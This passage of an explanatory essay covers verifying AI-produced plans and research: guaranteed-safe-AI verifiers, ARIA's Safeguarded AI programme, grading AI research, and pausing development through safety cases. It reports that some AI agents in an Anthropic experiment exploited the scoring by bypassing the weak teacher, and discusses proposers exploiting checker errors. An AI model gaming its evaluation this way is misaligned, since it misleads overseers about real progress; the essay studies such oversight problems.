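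Trials in small steps work when an early step would reveal the failure, as the calm-day test does for a faulty control, but they are unlikely to reveal failures caused by rare events. If a storm destroys the shared towers once in 20 years, a six-month trial has about a 2.5% chance of including one. Engineers have to find that danger by analysis before the trial begins, because some effects of a plan cannot be undone. Restoring the old limit does not help customers who have already lost power.

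No reference model supplies the right answers. The operator can check whether a simulator reproduces last winter's flows, but past accuracy is weaker evidence when a plan would put the grid into conditions it has never been in. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or control can also lead to unsafe decisions. Using two simulators built by different teams helps more than running one simulator twice as often. The operator can also compare each plan with leaving the grid as it is.

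Finally, developers may have trained the proposer on whether its plans pass the checks. The remedies from chip design carry over almost unchanged. The proposer should not be able to edit the requirements or see the final simulator, and engineers should examine some plans at random as well as the top scorers. Formal proof makes the checker harder to fool, but the training then favours plans that depend on errors in the model the proof relies on. For example, a plan that happens to treat the shared towers as separate looks better than one that accounts for the sharing.

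### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines an approach that aims to have machines do most of the evaluation while keeping strong guarantees. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the model, such as a proof or an upper limit on the chance of a violation.

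For the grid plan, the world model would contain the power-flow equations and ranges for weather, demand and equipment failures. The specification might cap the chance of a blackout at one in 1,000 a year. The verifier would have to show that the new limit and the automatic control keep the risk below that cap for every case in the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ordinary tests and automated attempts to provoke failures are in the lower half. A strong guarantee needs one of the top three levels: tests with a known limit on what they have not covered, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or a proof short enough for people to read. They argue that a sound upper bound is enough when the guarantee is a formal proof, because people then have to understand only the short program that checks the proof.

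Certificates can also cover a controller that runs without stopping. Suppose an AI controller keeps a grid's frequency near 50 hertz, and someone shows that it shrinks any error of up to half a hertz by at least 10% every second. Every such error then falls below a tenth of its starting size within 22 seconds. The checker only has to examine one second from each starting point, instead of every possible future. A real grid has thousands of interacting quantities, so the certificate is a formula, called a Lyapunov function, that combines them into one number that must keep falling. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for the British programme described below, Ammann proposes that AI systems search for such formulas and a small trusted program check them.

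### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated. Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies, of unequal strength.

They first answer that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each time step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in practice with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This is correct, but the guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. If ε is one in 1,000 per hour, the guarantee is 97.6% for a day and 0.016% for a year. A 99% guarantee for a year requires a model that is wrong no more than about once in 870,000 hours. The real chance of safety may be much higher than the guarantee, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but the proof doesn't establish this. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again, which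 keeps n small.

A second way to handle uncertainty is to model a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. A model of the grid might assume that a control-room operator could respond at any time within ten minutes or not at all, and the plan would have to be safe in every case. This avoids having to predict what people will do, which nobody can do exactly. The drawback is that many reasonable plans are rejected because they would be unsafe if everyone behaved as badly as the model allows.

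They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must have an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This doesn't show that the kind of model a verifier needs is possible. A verifier needs a model that people can inspect and that covers every harmful outcome, while the dangerous system only needs one good enough for a single plan, in whatever form training produced.

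Their last and best argument is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and in a formal model they are at least written down. In the grid example, an engineer could find the mistake about the towers by reading the simulator's list of lines. An assumption implicit in a neural network's training would have been much harder to find. Even so, an explicit assumption gets corrected only if someone with the right knowledge reads it, which again takes scarce human time.

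davidad's earlier design included a partial remedy for this. Some of its AI systems would search for events that the formal model allows but that people would find very surprising, and show them to the modellers. This would expose errors that produce surprising events, but it is less likely to expose omissions such as the shared towers, because a model without them produces no surprising event to show. For the same reason, it is hard to accept davidad's claim that people would notice before deployment if one of his assumptions failed.

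*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn simplified world models that software can analyse, with a measured error between the model and the agent's experience. That would reduce the work of writing models by hand. But measuring the error requires data from the situations that matter, and a grid operator, for example, has hardly any data on collapsing towers.

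Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup when observations contradict the model. Just turning the system off can be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car. On the grid, the backup is the old limit of 2,000 megawatts.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). davidad designed it and directed it at first. The original plan was to build tools for modelling and proof, train specialised AI systems to use them, and apply the result to physical systems such as energy grids. In April 2025, nine teams were starting work on methods for quantitative guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

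ARIA dropped the second part that November. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad said that general AI models had improved so fast that they would probably acquire most of the needed skills anyway. He had expected to reject every team that applied. Ammann, who succeeded him as director, writes that the £18 million set aside for training went to the tools instead. She also gives a political reason for the change. The programme had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", but timely international agreement had become less likely.

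The website for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme reports that the agency cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main effort to cybersecurity, though the first-round projects could finish. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure, including code on millions of Android devices. By August 2026 it was also inviting proposals for eight-week sprints on security-critical software with machine-checked proofs.

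The change makes sense for a programme due to end in 2027, because software gives quick feedback and attackers are getting better tools. The modelling objection is also weakest for software, because a programming language has exact rules and a proof about a program needs far fewer assumptions about the outside world. If the eight projects succeed, they will show that AI can greatly reduce the work needed to produce proofs, but they will provide little evidence about whether anyone can model a grid or an economy well enough.

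Ammann writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to read and understand. The programme therefore also funds tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. She lists as an open question how far AI systems can help if nobody can be sure that they are reliable.

### Judging research done by AI

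Research plans are a useful test case because AI systems already carry them out and the value of a result is often harder to check than the code that produced it. Two 2026 experiments scored such work in very different ways.

In what they call shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and asked each paper's own authors to grade the result. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each paper. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

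Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents succeed, and authors who act as graders may prefer their own approach to a question. But these graders were much better informed than ordinary reviewers, because they had spent months on the problem and had their own answer for comparison. The method cannot relieve the verification bottleneck, because it only works on questions that people have already worked through.

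In April 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which it gave copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which it called automated alignment researchers, a problem that a program could score. The agents had to train a strong AI model with answers from a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. For example, if the teacher gets 60% of questions right, training on correct answers gives 80%, and the agents' method gives 75%, the score is 0.75.

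Anthropic's human researchers scored 0.23 with the best existing methods they tried, while the agents scored 0.97. On new tasks, the agents' best method scored 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it in the company's own model training. Some agents also exploited the scoring. One noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, bypassing the teacher. The researchers found and disqualified such entries.

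The agents made impressive progress, but the researchers could measure it easily only because they already had the correct answers. Nobody will have the answers to the real problem that the experiment imitates. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a question without a score, the agents stalled and grading their work required experts. Research plans that come with a trustworthy score will therefore probably advance much faster than those that need judgement, regardless of which matter more.

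### Slowing the generator

If checking cannot keep up, people can also slow down whatever produces the work. For proposals, this sacrifices little quality. In the earlier example of a search ranked by an imperfect score, cutting the number of candidates from 10,000 to 100 lowered the quality of the winner from 2.7 to 1.8, a small loss relative to the hundredfold cut. A grid operator whose engineers can examine ten plans in 20 weeks has no reason to request a thousand every night.

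Slowing the development of AI systems themselves is a larger step. The argument for it is that each new model also has to be checked, and its developers may already use it widely inside the company before the checks are finished. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the safety case, a tool from safety-critical industries. It is a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. For the grid plan, it would set out the claim that the higher limit is safe, the supporting simulations and trials, and the assumptions about storms and reserves. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing AI systems as well as releasing them, and counts training as development, so a developer would have to make its case before a training run as well as before a launch.

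Companies have accepted weaker versions of this. METR, a group that tests AI systems, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026 and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

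Delay has drawbacks, though. If the grid plan waits 20 weeks for an engineer, the operator forgoes up to £17 million of wind power, far more than it would pay several engineers to check the plan sooner. A company that slows down alone may fall behind a competitor that checks less. More capable models also improve checking. ARIA stopped paying for specialised proof-writing systems because it expected general models to do the job, so a long halt in developing them could delay the tools that reviewers need. During a halt, people could still build checkers with existing models, which partly answers this objection.

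A pause also achieves little if nothing else changes. The team in the earlier queue example can check 10 designs a week, receives 12 and has a backlog of 52. If the generator stops, the team clears the backlog in just over five weeks. If the generator then restarts at the old rate, the backlog returns to 52 within six months. The team gains only if it uses the pause to add capacity for two more checks a week, or if the generator restarts more slowly.

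A rule based on safety cases avoids this problem because work resumes when the evidence exists, rather than on a fixed date. The hard part is deciding how much evidence is enough. An airline regulator can draw on decades of accident records, but nobody has such a record for a new AI model, and a standard that demands certainty would stop development for good. The developer also writes the case and profits if it is accepted. Outside reviewers would need access to the model and enough time to look for what the case leaves out, and there is already a shortage of people with the skills to do that.
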